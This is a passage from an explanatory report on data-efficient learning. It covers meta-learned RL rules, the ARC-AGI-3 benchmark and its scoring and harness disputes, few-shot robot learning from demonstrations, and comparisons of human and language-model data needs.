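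They tested the models on two games that were not in this training. In Maze, the model sees only the squares next to it, and in Mastermind it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. A control model trained on the same five games with a reward for single attempts. Success rates on the third attempt, for the version with 8 billion weights, were as follows:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
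|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Trained across attempts | 55% | 59% |

The model trained across attempts improved with each attempt in both games, while the control's success rate soon stalled or fell. After failing the maze on the first try, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new squares on its second try, the control visited 4.1, and the model trained across attempts visited 4.7. Ordinary training therefore produced most of the extra exploration, and the remaining advantage of the model trained across attempts in the maze probably comes partly from better use of what it had found.

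Larger models gained more, mainly on the later attempts. The version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a far more capable general model that OpenAI has since replaced. These comparisons of model size are somewhat flattering, because for each size Lin and colleagues reported the version from training that did best on the third attempt. Some test games were also newer to the models than others. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, a training game in which players also guess a hidden sequence and get feedback on each guess, whereas none of the training games involves finding a route. Three attempts at a small text puzzle are a much easier test of adaptation than the longer games of ARC-AGI-3.

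### Learning the rule itself

In all of these systems, the outer loop trains the network that acts, but it can instead train the rule by which other networks learn. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, learned such a rule and started each agent afresh, whereas MAML learned the starting weights and kept the learning rule fixed.

An ordinary rule is an equation that tells an agent how to change its weights after each batch of experience. Their system, DiscoRL, replaces part of that equation with a second neural network, the meta-network. It reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict. The agent's weights $\theta$ then move towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the system can find its own uses for them. If $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's weights, $L_\eta$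 for the loss it defines and $J_i$ for the reward that agent $i$ goes on to earn, the two loops are, slightly simplified:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_\eta(\theta_i), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i')$$

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents it trains learn nothing useful at first. The outer loop then adjusts those weights in the direction that would have increased the reward of a large population of agents, each in its own game.

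A forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned a whole update rule in this way in 2020, using very simple environments such as small grids, and the rule also worked on Atari games. DiscoRL used the Atari games themselves in its search, and its first version, Disco57, came from 57 of them. Oh and colleagues then used Disco57 to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that were not used in the search and have very different images and controls. A second version, Disco103, came from all three collections, and they tested both versions on three more unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. According to Oh and colleagues, the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones, and they improved as the search included more games and more varied ones.

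Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours. Gaspard also reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. DeepMind has released Disco103's weights, so anyone can now use it without repeating the search.

Gaspard also tested Disco103 with much smaller agents and only 4 million steps of training per game. In the table below, DQN is a well-known human-designed algorithm from about a decade ago. GREMLIN is Gaspard's own learned rule, found using 16 randomly generated games and a search that took far less compute than Disco103's. Higher scores are better.

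| | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six. In Breakout, Disco103 was hardly better than a rule with random weights, although Breakout is one of the Atari games it was learned from. The agents in this test read the game's memory instead of its images and had a fraction of the training that Oh and colleagues allowed, so the results don't contradict theirs. The results do suggest that a learned rule works well only within some range of agent sizes, training lengths and other conditions.

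In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) ran a more detailed check and also got mixed results. Disco103 did better than DQN on one task that runs without breaks and worse on another. Luo also reversed the controls of a simple game halfway through. Both algorithms train repeatedly on stored experience, and when their stores had the same capacity, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103. Emptying DQN's store at the reversal widened its lead. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better when the capacities were unequal, but DQN was then still training on experience from before the reversal.

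### Whether rules transfer better than skills

The Disco57 learning rule worked on games with different images and controls, which AdA could not attempt without new inputs and outputs. The rule can transfer this widely because it uses only rewards, actions and predictions, which every agent has. For the same reason, it contains almost nothing about any particular game, so each new agent starts from random weights and has to learn how to interpret the images and choose actions. The published Atari tests gave every agent 200 million steps, while AdA often improved on its second attempt, within about a minute. Disco57 supports the assumption in some forecasts that learning algorithms transfer widely, but it is not evidence that they make learning fast.

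The language-model experiment compares skills and learning more directly, because both models practised the same five games. The model that practised winning on a single attempt became slightly worse at Mastermind, while the one that practised improving over three attempts more than doubled its success rate. In Maze, which is less like the training games, single-attempt practice produced more than two-thirds of the gain that three-attempt practice did. A learned way of learning can also be as narrow as a skill. RL² had learned to search for the best machine only among the odd-numbered ones.

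## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games in as few actions as people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 to test whether an AI system can learn something new from as little experience as a person needs. Most of AdA's training and test tasks came from one generator. ARC Prize instead makes each game by hand, tries to keep it unlike any existing game, and tests general-purpose language models on games that the models' developers should never have seen. In March every leading model scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another that let it keep more of what it had worked out.

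### The puzzles that came before

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models also did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored much higher by reasoning at length before it answered.

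ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning per puzzle, which raised the average time people needed from about 30 seconds to 300. Reasoning models scored in single digits at first, according to the launch announcement that Willison (2025) quotes. By the end of that year, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

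ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes part of this rise to training on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or its colour code. It still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in these puzzles. A computer can generate such puzzles and check the answers, so a developer can train a model on millions of them. The model then has a very tight prior for this kind of puzzle, so it has little left to learn from the examples.

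### The games and the people who tested them

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a paint container the right way round and use it to recreate a target pattern in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player what the container is, what the keys do or that the pattern is a target.

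Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so the only useful prior knowledge concerns objects, simple geometry and physics, and things that pursue goals. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

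Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so testing them could leak the games. Another 55 games are fully private and kept for ARC Prize's own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, which should limit how much practising on the public set helps.

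To check that people could learn the games, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person played about nine games in 90 minutes, with one attempt at each, and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. Across the public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished one of the hardest.

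### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions $a_l$ that a model takes to finish level $l$ with a human baseline $h_l$, and squares the result:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. (ARC Prize gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula squares the cap and so allows 132%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so long reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

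Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the game's score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

A model that finishes three of five levels at the baseline pace gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, and playing those three levels faster would not raise its score for the game. The overall score is the average across games.

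At launch, the baseline for a level was the second-best of about ten players. That made luck too important, because in at least one level, a choice players made before they could know the shortest route could prevent them from matching the best players. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who finished the level. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels could make up for one slow level. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

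A score of 100% still requires playing far better than the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That is plausible, given that people failed to finish more than half of their attempts and an unfinished level scores zero. The baseline also leaves out anyone who got stuck, and squaring lowers a slow player's score by more than the capped bonus raises a fast player's.

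### Why the models failed in the spring

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested, at 0.5%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of these two models to find out what went wrong.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but never turned that into a rule for the whole game. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by the fourth step and the key that applied the paint by the sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan to aim the container and copy the pattern.

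The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout and used its actions to test ideas that made sense only in Breakout. A strong prior misled the model, as it did the biologist with the unusually long insect.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken interpretation of a game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

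ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but false theory, while GPT-5.5 came up with better ideas but didn't commit to any of them. Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the test, since OpenAI soon found that the software running the games was deleting most of its models' reasoning.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI examined it in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a list of past moves with short comments. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

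OpenAI ran the same model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

The dispute that followed was about which kinds of help are fair. ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them. Opus 4.6, using a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three public games, scored 97.1% on a version of a fourth and 0% on a fifth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings that were available to all of a developer's customers and not made for the benchmark, but ruled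 out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its standard harness and an adapter that uses each developer's memory features.

In the table below, the standard scores from October onwards come from the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
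|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The score probably comes from the adapter, because ARC Prize's other recent figures for leading models match their adapter scores.

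Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

The two columns also show where Astra's learning was stored. Its weights were the same in both harnesses and did not change during play, so anything it learned about a game had to be in the material carried from one move to the next, including its notes, its earlier reasoning and the record of its moves. When the harness removed some of that material, the model lost some of what it had learned. Laskin and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when their transformer mostly failed to improve because its input held only a fraction of an attempt.

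Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's scores across six levels of reasoning effort ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain presumably came mostly from how the adapter kept the history of the game.

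A score on the standard harness therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes for itself. Models have become much better at this, but the prompt has also changed slightly. Around June, when Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded it to invite models to carry notes forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

Models may have had some of this ability before it appeared in their official scores. TNW reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2% with the standard harness, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result for the same model with a general-purpose toolkit. These results are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, because ARC Prize does not normally verify results from outside harnesses and anyone can tune a harness to the public games.

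### How Astra played

Astra wrote short, precise notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the parts coloured 8 and 10. Other notes listed which cell to click for each operation, or recorded the turn number, the player's position and whether the player was carrying anything.

Such notes amount to a small symbolic model of the game, with its objects, its rules and the steps still to take. A player with a correct model saves actions because it can plan a whole level without trying anything out. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had often observed enough to build such a model but had not done so.

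ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, not even a notepad, so these runs can't fairly be compared with theirs.

ARC Prize's comparison with people used Astra with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By definition, about half of the people who finish a level match or beat its median, but doing that on nearly every level is much harder.

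This surprised ARC Prize, which before the launch had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions, because even a model that finished a game might need far more exploration. It says this is still true of brute-force methods. Leading models, however, tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it, and once they understand it, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

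### What the action count leaves out

Astra saved actions but used a lot of computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, so Astra was roughly ten times as expensive. Most of a tester's fee pays for their time, since the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

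Spending more on reasoning to take fewer actions can be worthwhile when experience is scarce or dangerous, but it is a poor trade when attempts cost almost nothing. If each wrong move ruins a laboratory sample, a few hundred dollars of reasoning may cost less than the samples it saves.

Training on similar games is harder to assess because ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of commercial models, though it tries to keep its official scores for systems that nobody has specially prepared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's jump, and that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible factors. Preparation can certainly help, since Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% using a system built for these games that runs offline, without the leading commercial models.

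If a developer trained a model on thousands of invented games, that would be meta-learning much like AdA's, with an outer loop that teaches the model how to investigate a new game. The model would still have to discover the rules of each private game by playing it, so solving the game in few actions would still mean that it needed less data to adapt. But the private games would then be new examples of a familiar kind of task, and the result would be weaker evidence of how well the model learns in unfamiliar fields. The private games have different mechanics, which makes simple memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out this broader preparation.

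The games are also unusually easy to learn from in one respect. They are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single try can show what a button does. A salesperson who tries a new pitch on one customer learns much less. Each game also has a fixed goal and shows the player when a level is complete, while in much real work people disagree about what counts as success.

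ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra artificial general intelligence. At the launch, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games have a narrow format and leave out the complexity of the real world. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize does regard the result as meaningful progress. Chollet said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be meaningful progress, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules.

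Astra also kept nothing it learned from one game to the next. It started each game with the same weights and an empty memory, while the human testers could use lessons from their first game in their ninth. This makes Astra's low action counts more impressive, but it also means that playing earlier games did not help it play later ones.

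## Robots learning new tasks from a few demonstrations

Robots work in a less predictable world than the games of ARC-AGI-3. A robot can drop a glass that it held safely a minute earlier, and a person then has to clean up. Training data for robots is therefore slow and expensive to collect, which makes learning from a few examples especially useful.

People seem to need very little data to learn such tasks. According to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks, even though developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's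 whole life as training.

The essay cites no source for the driving estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as data. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so counting only the 20 hours of practice would make the ratio more than 4,000 times larger. The standards also differ, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner, while a driverless taxi has to handle rare emergencies with nobody at the wheel. A company can also copy what its system has learned into every car, while each new driver has to practise from the start.

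The remote-control comparison leaves out what the operator already knows. A person can see where a cup is and roughly how to pick it up, and only has to learn how the arm follows their hands. A robot that works on its own needs software to find the cup, work out how to pick it up, and control the arm.

Physical Intelligence released the robot model π0.7 in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues at the company compared the model with people at folding T-shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. The people were ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice. None of them had folded shirts with those arms before, and they had no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7 succeeded in 80%. The model had trained on folding with smaller robots and on other tasks with the industrial arms, but never on folding with those arms.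 It gripped the cloth from straight above, while people operating the smaller robots often tilted the gripper.

The operators made only 30 attempts between them, so the true success rates could easily differ by ten percentage points. Each person also stopped after three attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have improved with an hour's practice.

### Fine-tuning a large robot model

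π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, and then train it to predict what people did in recorded demonstrations. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, report that three earlier imitation systems used an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. Complex work with two arms could take about 8,000.

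Fine-tuning a large model can reduce this number. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned its model on at most 100 demonstrations per task, which together took 15 minutes to an hour to perform. The success rate rose above 70% on seven of eight tasks. The tasks were short parts of longer jobs that the team had already chosen for other tests, such as the first fold of an origami fox. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a newer model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The announcement doesn't include success rates.

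In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist AI announced GEN-1, with more than half a million hours of prior data. The data for its base model came from people who wore recording devices during everyday physical activities, and none came from robots. The developers then used about one hour of robot data for each new task. They compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

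| | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is the clearest evidence that prior data helps. GEN-1 also learned from its own attempts and used several other new techniques, so its lead is not due to extra pretraining alone. The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

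An earlier experiment makes it less likely that the models had merely memorised the test setting. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, different people collected the pretraining data and the task data, in entirely different places. With 5.6 hours of task data, success still rose as pretraining increased.

The half a million hours of prior data is a little over five times the waking life of a 16-year-old. This gap is far smaller than the essay's estimate for driving, although a teenager can do much more than GEN-1. The prior data comes to 5,000 hours per task if spread over 100 tasks, and half an hour per task if spread over a million.

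### Showing the robot once

A developer can also leave the weights alone and put a demonstration in the robot's input, like a worked example in a language model's prompt. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes how to train a network for this. The developer takes two demonstrations of the same task. The network receives the whole of the first, $d$, and the situation $s$ at one moment in the second, and learns to predict the demonstrator's action $a$ at that moment:

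$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s,\, d)$$

If a cup stands on the left in the first demonstration and on the right in the second, copying the first movement would miss the cup. The network therefore has to infer the goal from $d$ and achieve it in the new scene.

In 2017 Finn and others used MAML, which changes the model's weights, for one-shot imitation. Early systems had trouble with tasks unlike those in training. In *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), a model trained on several tasks mostly failed when shown a substantially different task, though fine-tuning could teach it the new task quickly. Vosylius and Johns (2024), in *Instant Policy*, addressed the shortage of training data by generating arbitrary movements in simulation, much as TabPFN's designers generated tables. Their model learned various everyday tasks from one or two demonstrations.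 Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, notes that the range of tasks was still rather limited and describes them as picking things up and putting them down.

Dreczkowski and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Vosylius and Johns, supplied much more of the prior by hand. Their system, MT3, divides every task into moving to the right position and then making the right movement. It works in three steps:

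1. It searches its stored demonstrations for the one whose description and object shape best match the new task.
2. It estimates how the object's position differs from the demonstration and moves the gripper to the corresponding place.
3. It replays the recorded movement.

MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than four other methods did with 50. The test was small, with at most 36 attempts per score, and none of the other methods used a large pretrained robot model. The researchers then taught MT3 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each. This took less than 24 hours of a demonstrator's time, or under a minute and a half per task.

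Many of those tasks were closely related, because Dreczkowski and colleagues counted the same movement on a different object as a separate task, so unzipping a round pink handbag was a task of its own. Each task involved only one interaction with an object. The researchers expect an ordinary network to overtake MT3 once there are enough demonstrations, because MT3's built-in assumptions help when demonstrations are few but limit what it can learn from more of them.

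In August 2026 two companies reported that their models could learn a task from one demonstration without these built-in stages. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* covers ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that watches a video of a person and then attempts tasks of up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or cooking pancakes. For comparison, Skild AI used the same 100,000 hours of data to train a second version that takes written instructions instead of a video. The S1 scores below are for tasks the company kept out of training.

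| | Data from the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, demonstration in the input | one, lasting 3–12 seconds | 59% of attempts |
| GEN-1.5, after ten weight updates | about 50 demonstrations (5 minutes) | 83% of attempts |
| S1, video in the input | one demonstration | 66% of steps |
| Written-instruction version | none | 9% of steps |
| Written-instruction version, fine-tuned | 2,000 demonstrations | 86% of steps |

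Skild AI estimates that one demonstration in S1's input helps as much as about 380 demonstrations used to fine-tune the other version. However, S1's score is the average success rate per step, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If each step succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would complete ten steps without help in 1.6% of attempts. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so its real rate may be much higher, but the published score doesn't measure how often it finished a long task alone.

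GEN-1.5 has a different limit, which is that its input holds only 30 seconds, including both the demonstration and the robot's recent observations. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, Wired journalists watched the robots and found them inconsistent, and the company confirmed this. Another system, HOST, had a success rate similar to GEN-1.5's. One human video raised HOST's success rate from 17% to 62%, according to the Russian news report *Робота научили новому навыку по одному видео с человеком* (2026).

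Developers disagree about whether this ability requires a deliberate outer loop. Skild AI calls S1's pretraining an outer loop, because a demonstration specifies the task throughout training. Generalist AI used no such procedure and was surprised to find that GEN-1.5 could learn from its input. The company suggests that recordings of physical work may be bursty, like the training data that produced in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Paxton thinks that robot models often need specific training to learn from their input. The models' scores don't show which view is right, because GEN-1.5 and S1 were evaluated on different tests.

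### How new the tasks were

Generalist AI describes learning from so little data as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten updates changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the updates mostly adjusted existing skills. The developers did not deliberately add the test tasks to the pretraining data, but they also chose the tasks without regard to what the data contained. The data may well have included people opening similar jars.

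Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of the task. *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account of the model, reports that a long search through the training data then found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another project. When told only to load the potato, the robot completed part of the task. It did much better when a person told it what to do at each step.

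π0.7 succeeded 60–80% of the time on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that seemed new, and often more than 90% of the time on familiar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new when the dataset is so large. The model also followed instructions well in four kitchens and two bedrooms not in its training data. Varied training data seems to matter a great deal. On new short tasks, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%.

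Changes to the objects caused less trouble than changes to the movement. S1 still worked when the objects stood in different places from those in the video, or when similar objects replaced them. Its success fell significantly only when the new layout required the robot to do half of the actions with the opposite arm. GEN-1.5 could sometimes change its movements as well. After fine-tuning on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana and used a dustpan to lift the block. But Generalist AI selected these examples and didn't report how often such improvisation worked. In all of these studies, the developers chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves.

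### When attempts are slow

Language models can make up for inefficient learning with many attempts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the number at hundreds to thousands per problem in one common form of reinforcement learning. Developers can run these attempts at the same time, all from the same starting point. A thousand attempts at a ten-minute task, such as potting a plant, would take one robot about a week of non-stop work, plus the time to reset the scene. A hundred robots would need less than two hours, but each would need its own pot, soil and plant.

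One good demonstration can replace much of this trial and error if someone already knows how to do the task. Reliability still takes more data. A robot that fails a third of the time may be good enough to tidy toys, but not to handle irreplaceable laboratory samples. In Skild AI's tests, the fine-tuned version needed 2,000 demonstrations to reach an 86% success rate, and GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99%.

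Some data is easier to collect than demonstrations on a real robot. GEN-1.5 could carry out some tasks after a demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. People had coached π0.7 with step-by-step instructions, and Physical Intelligence used those instructions to train another model to do the coaching. The robot could then load the air fryer without a human coach, and nobody had to record new movements.

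A robot could also learn from its own attempts while its weights stay fixed, as AdA did in simulation. Skild AI's earlier LocoFormer does this for walking, adapting to unfamiliar robot bodies as experience builds up in its input. The one-demonstration tests of S1 and GEN-1.5 measured how well the robots used an example, not whether they improved over repeated attempts at a task.

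## Training language models on less text

Developers of language models started with text that people had already put online, whereas robot developers have to record most of their own data. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year. If both trends continue, developers will run short of fresh text long before they run short of computation, so it matters how much a model can learn from each word. People learn to speak, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the number of words used in a pretraining run.

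### How much language a person takes in

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words, which the essay rounds to 200 million. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. These ratios compare tokens with words, but they are so large that the difference hardly matters.

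A person and a language model don't end up knowing the same things. A leading model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which nobody learns from 200 million words, so some of the extra text gives the model broader knowledge. The ratio also doesn't measure how much text each needs to predict text equally well, because models were already better than people at guessing the next word by 2022, and a person never reaches their level. Most arguments about the ratio concern what else to count on the human side.

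One candidate is evolution, which shaped the brain long before any child was born. The essay argues that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. It puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. (Three billion letters with four possible values each take up only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens the point.) The essay suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain tries to achieve as it learns.

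This rules out a large store of inherited knowledge, but even a very short prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. McCoy and Griffiths reduced it tenfold with little more than a preference for short rules. Nobody knows how much less data a child needs because of the settings that evolution found. The essay also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill after pretraining, when an educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. That is a fair description of skills that developers train into the weights, but models sometimes need far less data when the material is in the prompt, as Gemini 1.5 did with the Kalamang grammar book.

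Word counts leave out what children see, hear and touch. With these included, the essay puts the total at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far less than a model's training text. Measured in bits, however, a child's input could exceed a model's. From recordings of guinea-pig eyes, researchers have estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so one eye would deliver about 250 terabytes. Forty trillion tokens of text, stored at two bytes each, take up 80 terabytes. But most of what an eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier, so the result depends on how much repetition one removes before counting.

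People who lack a sense provide better evidence than either estimate. Vision makes up nearly all of the brain's sensory input, measured in bits, yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. The essay adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That number is questionable, since a signed conversation can contain as much language as a spoken one, but the evidence from blindness is hard to dispute. A person can evidently do without most of the bits, though not necessarily all of them, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and asks questions. Asking questions may be especially valuable, because a child can ask about exactly what it has failed to understand, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

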